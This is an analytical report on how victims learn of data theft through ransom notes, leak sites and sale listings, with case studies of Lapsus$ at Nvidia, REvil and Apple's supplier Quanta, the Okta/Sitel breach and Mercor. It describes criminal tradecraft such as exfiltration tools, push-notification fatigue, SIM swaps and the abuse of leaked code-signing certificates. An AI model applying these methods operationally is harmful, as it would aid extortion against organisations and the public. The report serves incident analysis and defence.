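# Extortion demands and criminal leak sites as the first sign of stolen technology assets

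## How thieves announce a theft, and how often the victim hears it from them first

In data extortion, someone copies an organisation's files and threatens to publish or sell them unless the organisation pays or meets some other demand. The crime grew out of ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be opened without a key the attacker sells. Thieves usually take contracts, personnel files and other office paperwork. Sometimes they also take technology the company depends on, such as source code, chip designs, or the weights of an AI model, which are the learned numbers that anyone with suitable code can use to run it.

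The theft of a technology asset is easy to miss because the thief takes a copy, leaving the original in place and the company's products working. If nobody notices the intruder or the outgoing traffic, the first evidence may be a message from the thief. How much a company can rely on getting one depends on why thieves send them and to whom.

### From ransom note to free release

The most direct announcement is a ransom note on the victim's machines, usually a text file that the attacker leaves beside the encrypted data. In incidents that Google's security consultants handled in 2025, some intruders also changed Windows settings so that a ransom banner appeared whenever a computer started up (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026, *Ransomware Under Pressure*).

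A thief who copies files without encrypting any has to get the victim's attention another way, typically by emailing executives or phoning. The thief often provides a proof sample, which is a small part of the stolen files or a list of them, to make the claim believable.

Other announcements go to the public or to other criminals. A leak site is a website or channel where a criminal group names its victims, sets deadlines and publishes what it took. A sale listing is a post on a criminal forum that offers the files to a buyer, sometimes without any demand to the victim. In a free release, the thief publishes the files to punish a refusal to pay or to build a reputation. A company may learn of any of these from a journalist, a customer or a security firm that watches the forums.

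### Double extortion, step by step

Many of these announcements are part of double extortion, in which the attacker encrypts the victim's systems and also threatens to publish files copied from them. *#StopRansomware*, a March 2025 advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, describes how a group called Medusa does this.

Medusa's developers often start by recruiting a broker who can get them into a company's network, offering between $100 and $1 million. Once inside, the intruders map the network, largely with tools the company's own administrators might use, and pick out files worth taking. They copy these to their own servers with Rclone, a legitimate program for synchronising files. They push an encrypting program across the network only after they have copied the files. It shuts down backup, database and security services, deletes Windows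 recovery snapshots, encrypts the files and leaves the ransom note.

Medusa's ransom note gives the victim 48 hours to make contact through an anonymous chat page or an encrypted messenger. If the victim does not respond, the group phones or emails. It also runs a leak site, where it lists the victim's name with a countdown, the ransom demand and a link to a cryptocurrency wallet. Before the countdown ends, Medusa offers the stolen files for sale to anyone. The victim can add a day to the countdown for $10,000. After one victim paid the ransom, a second Medusa member claimed that the negotiator had stolen the money and asked for half of it again. The group had hit more than 300 organisations by February 2025 and, according to CISA (2026), more than 500 by April 2026.

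Everything before the encryption happens in silence, so the gap between copying and encrypting is the company's chance to discover the theft for itself. The gap varies a great deal. Kennelly, Goody and Shilko (2020), in *Navigating the MAZE*, studied intrusions by users of an earlier ransomware called Maze. In one of them five days passed between the copying and the encryption. In another the encryption followed at once. A third intruder had drawn up lists of what the file servers held about a month before any sign of copying. (CISA's account of another group, LockBit, has the encryption first and the copying second. That order seems less natural, since a network full of unreadable files puts everyone on alert.)

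Maze also started the routine, at least as a public practice. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) quoted Lawrence Abrams, founder of the security news site BleepingComputer, as saying that ransomware gangs had threatened for years to publish victims' files but had never done it. The security company Sophos likewise counts Maze among the first to carry out the threat in public.

In November 2019, the Maze ransomware group demanded 300 bitcoin, then about $2.3 million, from Allied Universal, a large American security staffing firm, according to Check Point Research. The firm did not pay, and the group released a sample of the stolen data that included contracts, medical records and encryption certificates. The sample was almost 700 megabytes, supposedly only a tenth of what the group had taken, according to a BleepingComputer report relayed by Dissent (2019) in *Allied Universal Breached by Maze Ransomware,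 Stolen Data Leaked*. The group threatened to release the rest if the firm still did not pay.

In mid-December 2019 the Maze group put up a website naming eight companies that had refused to pay. For each it gave the date of infection, the total volume of files allegedly taken, a few of the files themselves, and the names and network addresses of the infected servers. A rival gang, REvil, had announced similar plans days before. By May 2020 Kennelly and colleagues knew of more than 100 alleged Maze victims. They found that the attackers sometimes charged one fee for the decryption key and another for keeping the files private. They also found that the group's software let its users set a date on which the demand would double.

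The eight companies knew they had been attacked before the public did, because each had turned down a demand. KrebsOnSecurity confirmed that at least one of them had suffered a Maze infection that no news outlet had reported. In double extortion, then, the leak site is how other people learn of an attack that the victim usually already knows about. If the thief encrypts nothing and contacts nobody, however, the company may first learn of the theft from a public post.

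### What leak sites leave out

Researchers, journalists and insurers use leak sites to count attacks, but the sites are a poor record of them. The closest measurement comes from Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*. They checked LockBit's leak site every six hours for 532 days, from June 2023 to December 2024, and recorded 1,856 victims. LockBit was the most active ransomware group when the study began.

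The researchers divide the extortion into three stages: private talks, a public countdown, and publication or sale. Of the 981 victims they first saw during a countdown, 853 went on to publication and 128 disappeared from the site beforehand. Of those 128, 45 disappeared right after a police operation took LockBit's servers offline in February 2024. The remaining 83, or 8.5% of the countdown group, may have paid, though the researchers note that LockBit may also have decided the data was worthless or removed entries for operational reasons.

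The 8.5% leaves out victims who settled during the private talks and never appeared on the site, so it doesn't measure the share of all LockBit victims who paid. Pa Pa and colleagues could see those talks only through 41 chat transcripts that LockBit had made public, often after negotiations failed. In three of the transcripts, talks began up to ten days before LockBit posted the victim's name.

Google's analysts have found the same in other groups. Sadayappan and colleagues write that attackers typically post only victims who refused to start or finish negotiations. CISA and its foreign partners warn in *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors*, a 2023 advisory on LockBit, that some victims may never be named and that publication may come months after the attack, so the sites don't reliably show when a theft happened. Even a company that pays a very large ransom can remain anonymous. The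 largest known ransom, $75 million, went to a group called Dark Angels, and ODNI's *Worldwide Ransomware 2024*, a US intelligence assessment, identifies the payer only as a Fortune 50 company.

Entries also come down, and the published LockBit listings whose duration Pa Pa and colleagues could measure stayed up for a median of seven days. A "published" entry may not include all the stolen data. Some entries showed a sample and a price, with buttons to download the data, destroy it or extend the timer by 24 hours. Prices ranged from $14,000 to nearly $40 million.

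Posts on leak sites rose by almost 50% in 2025, to a record, but the rise is hard to interpret. Sadayappan and colleagues think part of it may come from more victims refusing to pay, and some posts are invented or repeat old claims.

A company whose source code or designs are at stake has a strong reason to pay before its name appears on a leak site, so the thefts that matter most may be the least likely to be listed.

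### Intrusion, theft and extent

A company can learn of an intrusion, a theft and the extent of the theft at different times and from different sources. The first sign of intrusion is the first evidence that someone got in, the first sign of theft is the first evidence that files were taken, and the first sign of extent is the first evidence of which files were taken.

Encryption reveals an intrusion at once because people cannot open their files, but it does not show whether data was stolen. For that, the company has to rely on the attacker's note and its own records, which even professional investigators can find inconclusive. Sadayappan and colleagues report "confirmed or suspected" data theft in about 77% of the ransomware intrusions they reviewed for 2025, up from 57% in 2024. "Suspected" covers cases where investigators could not be sure.

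The extent of a theft is even harder to confirm. Allied Universal could examine the 700 megabytes that Maze released, but the claim that this was a tenth of the total came from the thieves. A company with good logs can check such a claim against what left its network, if those logs still exist. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, points out that many organisations keep logs for 90 days, while some intruders have stayed for nearly 400. When a company discovers an intruder that late, it has lost the record of how the intruder got in and much of the evidence of what the intruder touched, so the thief may hold the only full list of the stolen files.

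If a company misses an intrusion, a late extortion demand can reveal both the intrusion and the theft. In the first half of 2025, callers tricked employees at a number of companies into approving an application that the attackers controlled, which gave the attackers access to data in the companies' cloud software. Extortion notes under the name ShinyHunters arrived only later, after a delay long enough that Google's analysts track the theft and the extortion as the work of two separate groups.

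### Who speaks first

The best figures on who tells the victim come from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that companies hire to investigate break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers its 2025 investigations and reports who first revealed each intrusion and the dwell time, the number of days an attacker is inside a system before being detected.

| Source of the first word | Share of cases, 2025 | Share of cases, 2024 | Median dwell time, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 |
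|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 43% | 9 days | 10 days |
| An outside body, such as the police or a security firm | 34% | 43% | 26 days | unclear |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 7 days | 5 days |
| All cases | 100% | 100% | 14 days | 11 days |

The attackers' 14% share for 2024 was calculated by subtracting the other two shares from the total. Mandiant gives two medians for outside notification in 2025, 26 days in a chart and 25 in the text. The table uses 26 because that figure covers only outside bodies. Mandiant compares the 25 days with 11 in 2024, but the 2024 figure probably also includes notifications from attackers, who tend to notify victims sooner, so part of the apparent increase may come from a difference in counting.

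Victims first heard of the attack from the attacker in about one in seven of Mandiant's investigations. This happened in 44% of ransomware cases (49% in 2024) and 10% of all other cases. Ransomware made up only 13% of the investigations, so it contributed roughly 6 percentage points to the overall share, and other cases contributed roughly 9. More than half of the attackers' announcements therefore came in cases without ransomware.

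When the attacker announces the theft, dwell time measures how long the attacker chose to wait, so the seven-day median doesn't show that victims are good at detecting intrusions. Extortionists have reason to hurry because they could lose their leverage if they are discovered. The median was 122 days in the espionage cases, where attackers have reason to stay, and also 122 days for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities.

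Another limit is that Mandiant's categories record how a victim first learned of an intrusion, which may not be how it learned of the theft. A company that spots an intruder on its own counts among the 52%, even if it learns only from a later demand that its files were stolen. A company that hears about its own leak-site entry from a security firm would presumably count under outside notification, even though the thief was the source of the news.

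### Thefts without a demand

Mandiant recorded no extortion over the data in about 60% of the data thefts it found in 2025, which gives a rough estimate of how many thieves make no demand. Its investigators found evidence of data theft in 40% of that year's cases (37% in 2024). In 10% of all cases, the same share as in 2024, the attacker used stolen data for extortion without encrypting anything. In another 6%, the attacker used stolen data for extortion and also encrypted systems. The two groups do not overlap, because Mandiant counts only the 6% as ransomware cases. Extortion over stolen data therefore occurred in 16% of cases, leaving 24% with theft but no recorded extortion, or three-fifths of the cases with data theft.

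By the same sum, demands could have been the first sign of at most two-fifths of the thefts. The real proportion must be lower, because some of the companies that received demands had already found the theft themselves. Sale listings and free releases could have alerted other victims, but Mandiant does not count them separately.

The three-fifths figure is not specific to stolen technology. In many of the thefts, the intruders took passwords and information about the network to help them get further in, and this material would be a weak basis for a ransom demand. Source code can serve the same purpose. Mandiant handled several cases in which intruders targeted code repositories, which hold a program's source code and its history of changes, and searched them for passwords and keys. A thief who plans to use those keys has good reason to keep quiet while they still work.

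The sample consists of one firm's clients, and a company that has just received a ransom demand is more likely to call in investigators than one that suspects nothing. The figures also exclude thefts that nobody noticed because the thief left no trace that anyone found and never made contact. The true share of thefts without a demand is therefore probably higher than three-fifths.

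## Nvidia, 2022: a demand to change the product instead of paying money

In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, an American designer of graphics processors (GPUs) for video games and AI, and copied source code and staff passwords. It threatened to publish more unless Nvidia changed how its gaming cards handled cryptocurrency. Nvidia knew about the intrusion before the group said anything in public, but it is harder to establish whether the company also knew that files had been taken.

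### From the outage to the confirmation

Nvidia says it learned of the incident on Wednesday, 23 February. Late that evening it asked journalists to hold back a minor announcement planned for the next day and gave no reason, according to TechYes' *Nvidia incident alleged cyberattack february 2022* (2022). The company's email and developer tools were reportedly down for two days.

*Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022) dates the extortion group's first claim to Thursday, 24 February. On Friday Nvidia told BleepingComputer that it was investigating an "incident" and still evaluating its nature. Vumetric's *GPU giant Nvidia is investigating a potential cyberattack* (2022) reported that it was not yet known whether the intruders had taken any data. Bloomberg cited a source who called the incident a ransomware attack, but Nvidia later said it had no evidence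 of ransomware on its systems.

Over the weekend, Lapsus$ claimed to hold 1 terabyte of Nvidia's data and shared what it said were employees' password hashes (passwords stored in scrambled form). *Ransomware with a difference* (Ducklin, 2022) quotes a message in which the group said it had been in Nvidia's network for about a week and had quickly gained administrator rights on many machines. By Monday, 28 February, the group had made a demand about Nvidia's gaming cards, and it released a large archive of source code at about the same time.

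Nvidia confirmed the theft on Tuesday, 1 March, in a statement reported in Vumetric's *NVIDIA confirms data was stolen in recent cyberattack* (2022). The company said the intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and had begun leaking them online.

The earliest public claim came a day after the date Nvidia gave for learning of the intrusion, so the claims were not its first sign of a break-in. They were the first public sign of theft, appearing up to five days before Nvidia confirmed it. Nvidia may already have found the theft itself by then, because companies often confirm a loss only once they are sure of it. The leaks also helped show the extent of the theft, since Nvidia could treat the published files as a minimum. Its staff were still analysing the stolen information on 1 March.

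Nvidia did not explain what alerted it on 23 February, but it may have been the outage. Microsoft (2022), which tracked Lapsus$ across many victims, found that the group often deleted a victim's systems after copying the data, in order to set off the victim's crisis response. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) similarly found that in most of the disruptive attacks, the damage came before the victim knew about the intruder. (The Board was a panel of officials and industry experts that examined major cyber incidents for the US government.) But Nvidia could also have found the intruder first and caused the outage by taking its own systems offline.

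The other possibility is that the first sign was a private message from the thieves. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, published on 3 March 2022, reports that the group first asked for money, but gives no date for the request. If it arrived before Nvidia noticed anything, it would have been the first sign of both the intrusion and the theft. No public evidence supports this or rules it out.

### The limiter and why its source code mattered

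The case became famous for a demand about a feature called Lite Hash Rate, or LHR. In 2022 people could still earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by mining, which meant having computers perform enormous numbers of calculations. A machine's hashrate is the speed at which it does them. Ducklin explains that a good GPU mined five to ten times as fast as an ordinary processor on the same amount of electricity, so mining syndicates bought gaming cards in bulk. Scalpers did the same and resold the cards well above the retail price when official supplies ran out. Gamers, who might buy one or two cards each, lost out to both groups.

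Nvidia introduced LHR in February 2021 with the RTX 3060 and extended it to its other gaming cards during the year. The driver, which is the software a computer uses to control the card, checked for calculations that looked like Ethereum mining and halved their speed, while graphics ran at full speed. At the same time, Nvidia launched a separate line of processors for professional miners that could not produce graphics. Nvidia meant the limiter to keep gaming cards available to gamers, but it also divided the company's customers into two markets.

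Many gamers approved of Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, but people who used one card for both gaming and mining did not, and one of Ducklin's readers asked why the limit did not break antitrust law. Lapsus$ could therefore present its demand to remove the limit as a favour to customers, which would have been harder with a demand for money.

The stolen source code gave the group leverage because much of the limiter was software. A programmer who has only the finished driver must work out from machine instructions how it recognises mining. With the source code, the programmer can find the check, remove it and build a new driver. SemiAnalysis reports that Lapsus$ did this. If the new driver worked, Nvidia had no obvious way to make people who already owned the cards stop using it. Ducklin, however, asked whether the group had a working bypass.

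The group also claimed to have a folder of hardware files, which it called "hw", and threatened to leak it if Nvidia kept the limiter. Ducklin took the folder to be the whole terabyte. SemiAnalysis put it at 250 gigabytes and wrote that, according to the group, it included chip designs in Verilog, a language engineers use to describe a chip's circuits before manufacturing.

### Three demands and a sale

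If SemiAnalysis is right, the extortion began with a request for payment. According to Cyber Daily, prosecutors later alleged in a London court that two teenagers had demanded a ransom from Nvidia and threatened to leak its data if it did not pay. Neither account gives the amount demanded.

The second demand, public by 28 February, was for an update to remove every LHR restriction from the 30-series, Nvidia's gaming cards at the time. "We decided to help mining and gaming community", the group wrote. It promised to "forget about" the hardware folder if Nvidia complied.

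A few days later the group also demanded that Nvidia make its GPU drivers for Windows, macOS and Linux open source "from now on and forever". If Nvidia did not agree by Friday, 4 March, the group threatened to publish the complete chip files for all of Nvidia's recent GPUs, including the RTX 3090 Ti and models still to come. The Daily Swig's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers* (2022) quotes the demand and Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, who could not think of another incident with such odd non-cash demands. Callow guessed that the thieves were miners or gamers who had failed to get cash and wanted better performance from their cards.

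Meanwhile the group was selling its bypass. SemiAnalysis gives the price as $10 at first and later $1 million. The Cyber Safety Review Board says the group also wanted a share of the buyer's proceeds, and that nobody knows whether it made any money. The Board places the offer after the extortion had failed, but TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* (2022) describes the bypass as already on sale on 28 February, alongside the demand to remove LHR. Ducklin points out that nobody would pay for a bypass if Nvidia removed the limiter for everyone.

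Nvidia had little reason to agree to the demands, because the group would have kept its copies of the files anyway and had added a new demand within days of the previous one. By 3 March, Nvidia had not agreed to any of them. LHR lost its purpose that September, when Ethereum stopped using mining to confirm transactions.

A demand to change a product is also harder to settle quietly than a ransom, which a company can pay before its name appears on a leak site. If Nvidia had removed the limiter, anyone with a 30-series card could have measured the difference, and any open-source drivers it released would have been public. A thief who wants a product changed is more likely to publicize the theft than one who wants money, though the company may not learn of it any sooner.

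### What the group published

The archive released around 28 February was an 18.8-gigabyte file. TechPowerUp reports that it unpacked to 75 gigabytes and more than 400,000 files, most of them source code. According to SemiAnalysis, these included drivers for gaming cards and for the GPUs that run AI in data centres, as well as the code for DLSS, Nvidia's AI method for sharpening game graphics. The archive also held configuration files for two generations of chips that Nvidia had not yet released, and the tools the company used to simulate and test its designs.

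SemiAnalysis called the leak a disaster for Nvidia and for Western national security. It argued that Chinese chip companies could study the files to catch up, while Western competitors would avoid them for legal and ethical reasons. It thought the Verilog files would do even more harm, though it allowed that they might be encrypted. SemiAnalysis made this forecast within days of the leak and based it partly on the group's own description of files that nobody else had seen. SemiAnalysis itself mentions an earlier case that suggests caution, in which a thief demanded $100 million over Verilog files for a GPU made by AMD, Nvidia's rival, and the files turned out to be incomplete and unintelligible.

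It is uncertain how much data Lapsus$ took from Nvidia. Nvidia did not confirm the figure of 1 terabyte. Prosecutors alleged about the same amount at the trial, according to Hackread's *Teenagers Face Trial for Hacking BT, Nvidia, Rockstar Games, Revolut, Uber*, but the figure originally came from the thieves. The Cyber Safety Review Board puts the amount released at about 150 gigabytes, less than the claimed size of the hardware folder, which suggests that the group never published the whole folder. However, compression makes the sizes hard to compare, as the first archive quadrupled in size when unpacked.

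The first harm that others could confirm came from smaller files. More than 70,000 employee email addresses and password hashes leaked, and Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach* records that people cracked many of the hashes and shared them.

The leak also contained two code-signing certificates, which a software company uses to sign its programs digitally so that a computer can check who made them and whether anyone has altered them since. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* explains that Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers. Criminals could therefore pass off malicious software as Nvidia's, and ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reported within weeks that they were doing so. Because drivers run with deep access to a computer,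 even expired certificates were useful to criminals, who could use them against people with no connection to Nvidia.

Nvidia replaced all its network credentials, tightened its network's defences, called in outside investigators and notified the police. It said it did not expect any disruption to its business.

### Did Nvidia strike back?

Lapsus$ complained that Nvidia had hacked it in return and encrypted the stolen data. TechPowerUp reported that the claim spread through screenshots shared by vx-underground, a group that collects and publishes malware. In a later message quoted by Security Affairs, Lapsus$ explained how it thought this had happened. Nvidia let employees connect to its network from outside only if their computer was enrolled in mobile device management, a system that lets a company's administrators control staff devices. The thieves had enrolled a virtual machine, a simulated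 computer running on a real one. They said Nvidia had used the management system to reach that machine and encrypt its contents, but that they had a backup.

The explanation is technically plausible. Device management systems commonly let administrators lock, erase or encrypt an enrolled machine. In other intrusions, Microsoft found that Lapsus$ joined its own machines to victims' networks and downloaded stolen files to them. If Nvidia did encrypt the machine, it may have done so without breaking into anything. Its staff could have sent a command to a device that the thieves had enrolled in Nvidia's management system, or the system could have applied a standard encryption policy without anyone at Nvidia knowing whose machine it was.

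But the only evidence that it happened comes from the thieves, who had reason to present themselves as victims. Nvidia mentioned no such action in its public statement or its later account to investors. Its remark about finding no ransomware concerned its own systems, so it is not evidence either way.

If the claim is true and Nvidia's staff deliberately encrypted the stolen files, they had found the theft before the thieves announced it. The public messages would then have given Nvidia evidence only of how much had been stolen.

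### A group that wanted an audience

Lapsus$ emerged in 2021, and its members were mainly in the United Kingdom and Brazil. By April 2022 investigators knew of eight to ten members, some of them teenagers. The group ran a public Telegram channel, where it announced attacks to tens of thousands of followers, advertised for insiders at companies it wanted to break into, and held polls on whom to attack next.

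Lapsus$ relied more on deceiving people than on new hacking techniques. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes how Lapsus$ and similar groups bought stolen passwords, then sent an employee one login request after another until the employee approved one. They also talked help desks into resetting accounts, and they used SIM swaps, which moved a victim's phone number to a phone they controlled, to receive the victim's login codes. Lapsus$ offered as much as $20,000 a week to phone company insiders who would carry out these swaps. The Nvidia intrusion fits this pattern. The company told investors that the intruders had obtained network credentials and then got past its second login check "through deception". A month before that intrusion, attackers had reached the login company Okta through a contractor's computer.

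Lapsus$ said it only wanted profit. Researchers told the Board that fame, amusement and politics may also have motivated the group. In December 2021, for instance, it attacked Brazil's Ministry of Health, and its chats suggest that it strongly opposed the country's pandemic policies. The FBI told the Board it had no evidence that anyone had paid the group a ransom or that the group had sold stolen data, though it could not rule out secret payments. Other experts said that some victims had paid.

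Much of this extortion was careless. In one case the Board reviewed, attackers emailed a technology company's executives, who ignored the messages, and nothing further happened. Another company received several demands with different sums and deadlines while the thieves were auctioning its source code. Microsoft found that Lapsus$ sometimes published what it had stolen without making any demand.

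Ordinary extortionists use publicity to pressure their victims, but Lapsus$ seems to have wanted it for its own sake. A victim could therefore expect to hear about a theft even when announcing it would not make the group any money. One exception was the group's theft of source code from T-Mobile, which came to light through private chats that reached the journalist Brian Krebs. The Board does not mention any public boast about it in its account.

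### Microsoft: a boast during the theft

In March 2022 Lapsus$ announced that it had broken into Microsoft and taken source code. It then offered about 37 gigabytes, covering more than 250 projects, for download on Telegram.

Microsoft found that Lapsus$ had compromised a single account with limited access. The company's security staff were already investigating that account because of threat intelligence when the group announced its claim. The announcement led them to act faster, and they cut the intruders off during the operation. The Cyber Safety Review Board also mentions at least one victim that was able to disrupt the copying of its data because the attackers had publicly claimed access.

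Microsoft, too, had a sign of intrusion before the thieves' public announcement. It does not say whether it knew by then that anyone was copying source code, so the announcement may still have been its first sign of theft. It also does not say where the threat intelligence came from. If it came from someone watching the group's conversations, the thieves had already revealed the intrusion there before announcing it publicly.

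The announcement helped Microsoft more than the Nvidia announcement helped Nvidia, because the theft was still under way and could be stopped. A more patient thief would not have announced the theft before finishing it, and the warning still came too late to prevent the loss of 37 gigabytes. Microsoft played down that loss, saying that its security does not rely on keeping its code secret.

### The prosecutions

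British police had arrested one of the group's leading figures before the Nvidia theft came to light. They first arrested Arion Kurtaj, a teenager from Oxfordshire, on 24 January 2022 and took his phones and laptops, according to the Court of Appeal's *Arion Kurtaj v R* (2025). They arrested him again on 30 March and 22 September. Prosecutors said he had been attacking the game developer Rockstar Games moments before police entered his room in September. In October 2022 Brazilian police arrested another suspected member of the group.

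Kurtaj went on trial in London in 2023 with a younger co-defendant. The judge had found Kurtaj, who is autistic, unfit to plead, so the jury decided only whether he had committed the acts, not whether he was guilty. In August it found that he had done everything alleged in the 12 charges. It convicted the co-defendant of hacking, fraud and blackmail against Nvidia (Fudzilla, 2023).

A senior Nvidia security director gave evidence about the attack and produced the company's internal report on it. The trial judge said the defence could not realistically dispute that the attacks had taken place, only who was behind them. The 2022 theft is therefore much better established than the one claimed in November 2026, when an unproven listing offered Nvidia files for sale.

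In December 2023 Kurtaj received a hospital order with no time limit, and the co-defendant received a youth rehabilitation order with 18 months of supervision, according to the City of London Police. The Court of Appeal dismissed Kurtaj's appeal in September 2025. It held that the jury should not have heard about his earlier hacking convictions, but that the rest of the case against him was very strong.

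The judgment also named the co-defendant, Thalha Jubair, who was by then an adult. According to Krebs on Security, US prosecutors charged Jubair with hacking offences that same month, alleging that he was a core member of Scattered Spider, a group they blame for extorting at least $115 million.

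## Apple's drawings at Quanta, and other thefts from suppliers

Lapsus$ took Nvidia's files from Nvidia's own network, where the company's staff could search for traces of the intruder. Companies also hand valuable files to suppliers. A manufacturer needs drawings of the product it assembles, and a firm that prepares data for an AI model needs to know what the developer wants the model to learn. If someone steals those files from the supplier, most of the evidence is on the supplier's machines, and the files' owner may not know about the theft until the supplier or the thief discloses it.

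### REvil turns from Quanta to Apple

Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese company, is the world's largest laptop manufacturer and assembles Apple products from designs Apple provides. In April 2021 the ransomware group REvil claimed to have broken into Quanta's network and copied its files. A source familiar with the negotiations told The Record that the group had asked Quanta for $50 million (*Ransomware gang tries to extort Apple hours ahead of Spring Loaded event*). Tom's Hardware's *REvil Ransomware Group Reportedly Drops Apple Threat* gives the deadline as 27 April.

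According to REvil, Quanta refused to pay. On Sunday, 18 April, the group's spokesman hinted on a forum at the "loudest attack ever". On Tuesday, hours before Apple presented its new iMacs and iPads, REvil posted 21 screenshots of MacBook schematics on its leak site. It threatened to publish more every day until Apple or Quanta paid, and recommended that Apple "buy back the available data by May 1". It did not publicly name a price for Apple.

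The Star's *Apple targeted in US$50mil ransomware hack of supplier Quanta* (2021), a Bloomberg report, describes 15 of the images as showing the inside of what looked like a MacBook designed as recently as March 2021. REvil later added schematics of the iMacs that Apple had just shown, according to Tom's Guide's *Ransomware gang wants Apple to 'buy back' stolen blueprints*. Apple's launch brought the group publicity but also gave it a reason to hurry, since drawings of a secret product lose much of their value to an extortionist once the product is public. In The Record's assessment, the drawings were not especially sensitive, as they seemed to contain only assembly information and technical details.

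Dmitry Smilyanets, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, told The Record that this was the first major case in which a ransomware gang had publicly asked a victim's customer to pay after the victim refused. REvil said it was also negotiating with "several major brands" over drawings and personal data. Outsiders could not easily tell which brands it meant. The Record listed Dell among Quanta's known customers, but Dell told Tom's Guide that it had no relationship with Quanta.

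Fortune (2021), citing the technology site MacRumors, reported that REvil had "mysteriously removed" its references to the Apple extortion in April, before the deadline it had given the company. Neither Apple nor Quanta has said that it paid. As with the entries that vanished from LockBit's site, the removal alone does not show that anyone did.

### What Apple could see

Apple presumably knew which drawings it had given Quanta, and by comparing REvil's screenshots with the originals it could learn whether the images were real and perhaps how recent the stolen versions were. It could not learn from them when the thief got in or what else the thief had copied. Even if Apple logged every drawing that Quanta downloaded, the log would not show whether someone later stole the files from Quanta.

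Apple depended on Quanta for the rest, and Quanta published very little. In a statement quoted in Mamul.am's *Apple Targeted in $50 Million Ransomware Hack of Supplier Quanta*, Quanta acknowledged attacks on "a small number of Quanta servers" and said it had reported "abnormal activities" to law enforcement and data protection authorities. It reported no material effect on its business and did not say whether it had lost any data, or how much.

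If REvil's account of the negotiations is right, Quanta knew about the break-in before the post of 20 April. The post may have been Apple's first sign of the theft, unless Quanta had warned Apple privately. Apple told The Record only that it was looking into the incident.

### Okta: two months between the intrusion and the screenshots

Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, had a similar problem in 2022 with Sitel, a support contractor. The Lapsus$ intruders took little more than screenshots, but Okta published unusually exact dates, so readers can trace the warning from one company to the next.

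The timeline below combines one Okta (2022) released after the screenshots appeared with VentureBeat's description of a leaked part of the investigators' report. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2022 | What happened | What Okta knew |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | An attacker entered Sitel's network | Nothing |
| 20 January, 23:18 | Okta received an alert that someone had added a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account from a new location | Someone had tried to take over one account and failed |
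| 21 January | Okta suspended the account and sent Sitel technical evidence; Sitel hired investigators | An investigation was under way at Sitel |
| 28 February | The investigators finished their analysis | No findings yet |
| 10 March | The date on the investigators' report to Sitel | No findings yet |
| 17 March | Sitel sent Okta a summary | The summary's findings, but not that screenshots existed |
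| 22 March, 03:30 | Lapsus$ published screenshots | By 05:00, that they came from the January intrusion |
| 22 March, 12:27 | Sitel sent Okta the full report | The investigators' full findings |

Okta therefore saw the first sign of an intrusion attempt two months before Lapsus$ published the screenshots, and Okta itself had alerted the contractor. The screenshots were the first sign that the attacker had reached Okta's internal tools. Okta took 90 minutes to connect them to the January alert and received the full report about seven and a half hours later.

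The screenshots appeared 60 days after Sitel hired the investigators on 21 January. The analysis took 38 of those days and the report another 10. Sitel then had the report for a week before it sent Okta the summary, and the screenshots appeared five days later. The investigation therefore accounted for most of the delay, but the investigators worked for Sitel, so Okta had no findings of its own to act on while it waited. In *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022), Okta says it made an error and should have "more actively and forcefully compelled information from Sitel". It also admitted that it should have moved faster once it had the summary.

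Sitel disputed the criticism, saying it had notified possibly affected clients on 21 January and stayed in regular contact with them, according to The Record's *Sitel blames Okta breach on ‘legacy’ network from acquisition*. Both accounts can be true, because a client can receive regular updates about an incident at its contractor without learning what the attacker saw.

Okta's customers had even less direct access to the evidence than Okta did. Okta did not warn them in January because it believed it had stopped an attempt on a single account. In its first public reply to the screenshots, Okta (2022) told them the contractor had investigated and contained the matter.

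### Why Okta's own logs were not enough

Okta could see the failed login on 20 January because it went through Okta's systems. But the attacker also gained remote control of a support engineer's computer that was already logged in to Okta. Sitel owned and managed that computer. Anything the attacker did on it would have looked to Okta like the engineer's work.

After the screenshots appeared, Okta estimated the maximum number of customers that could have been affected. It went through more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose account any Sitel engineer had opened between 16 and 21 January. The total was 366, about 2.5% of its customers, and included those whose accounts were opened for legitimate support work.

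A month later, Okta (2022) lowered the number of affected customers to two. A forensic report it had commissioned concluded that the attacker had controlled one workstation for 25 consecutive minutes on 21 January and opened both customers' accounts. The attacker had also viewed limited information in other programs, such as the chat service Slack, but had not managed to change any settings or reset any passwords.

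Okta ended its relationship with Sitel and decided to directly manage every outside device that could access its support tools. It said this would let it tell customers about the "actual impact, rather than potential impact" of an incident. Okta would then hold the kind of records it had been missing, instead of having to request them from the next contractor.

### Mercor: the sale of an AI supplier's data

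Mercor recruits experts in subjects such as medicine and law to help produce training data for AI models. According to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026), the company's customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A thief who breaks into such a company might learn what several competing developers are trying to teach their models.

The break-in began with a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches victims by tampering with software or services they get from someone else. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys from the computers it was installed on. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the company's experts, says the malware gave an intruder access to some of Mercor's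 systems between 24 and 30 March.

According to Claim Depot, a website about compensation claims, a Telegram post offered Mercor's data for sale on 30 March, the last day of that access. Lapsus$ said it had the data, though it is unclear how the group got it. TeamPCP had announced that it wanted to work with extortion groups, so one group may have stolen the keys and another sold the files.

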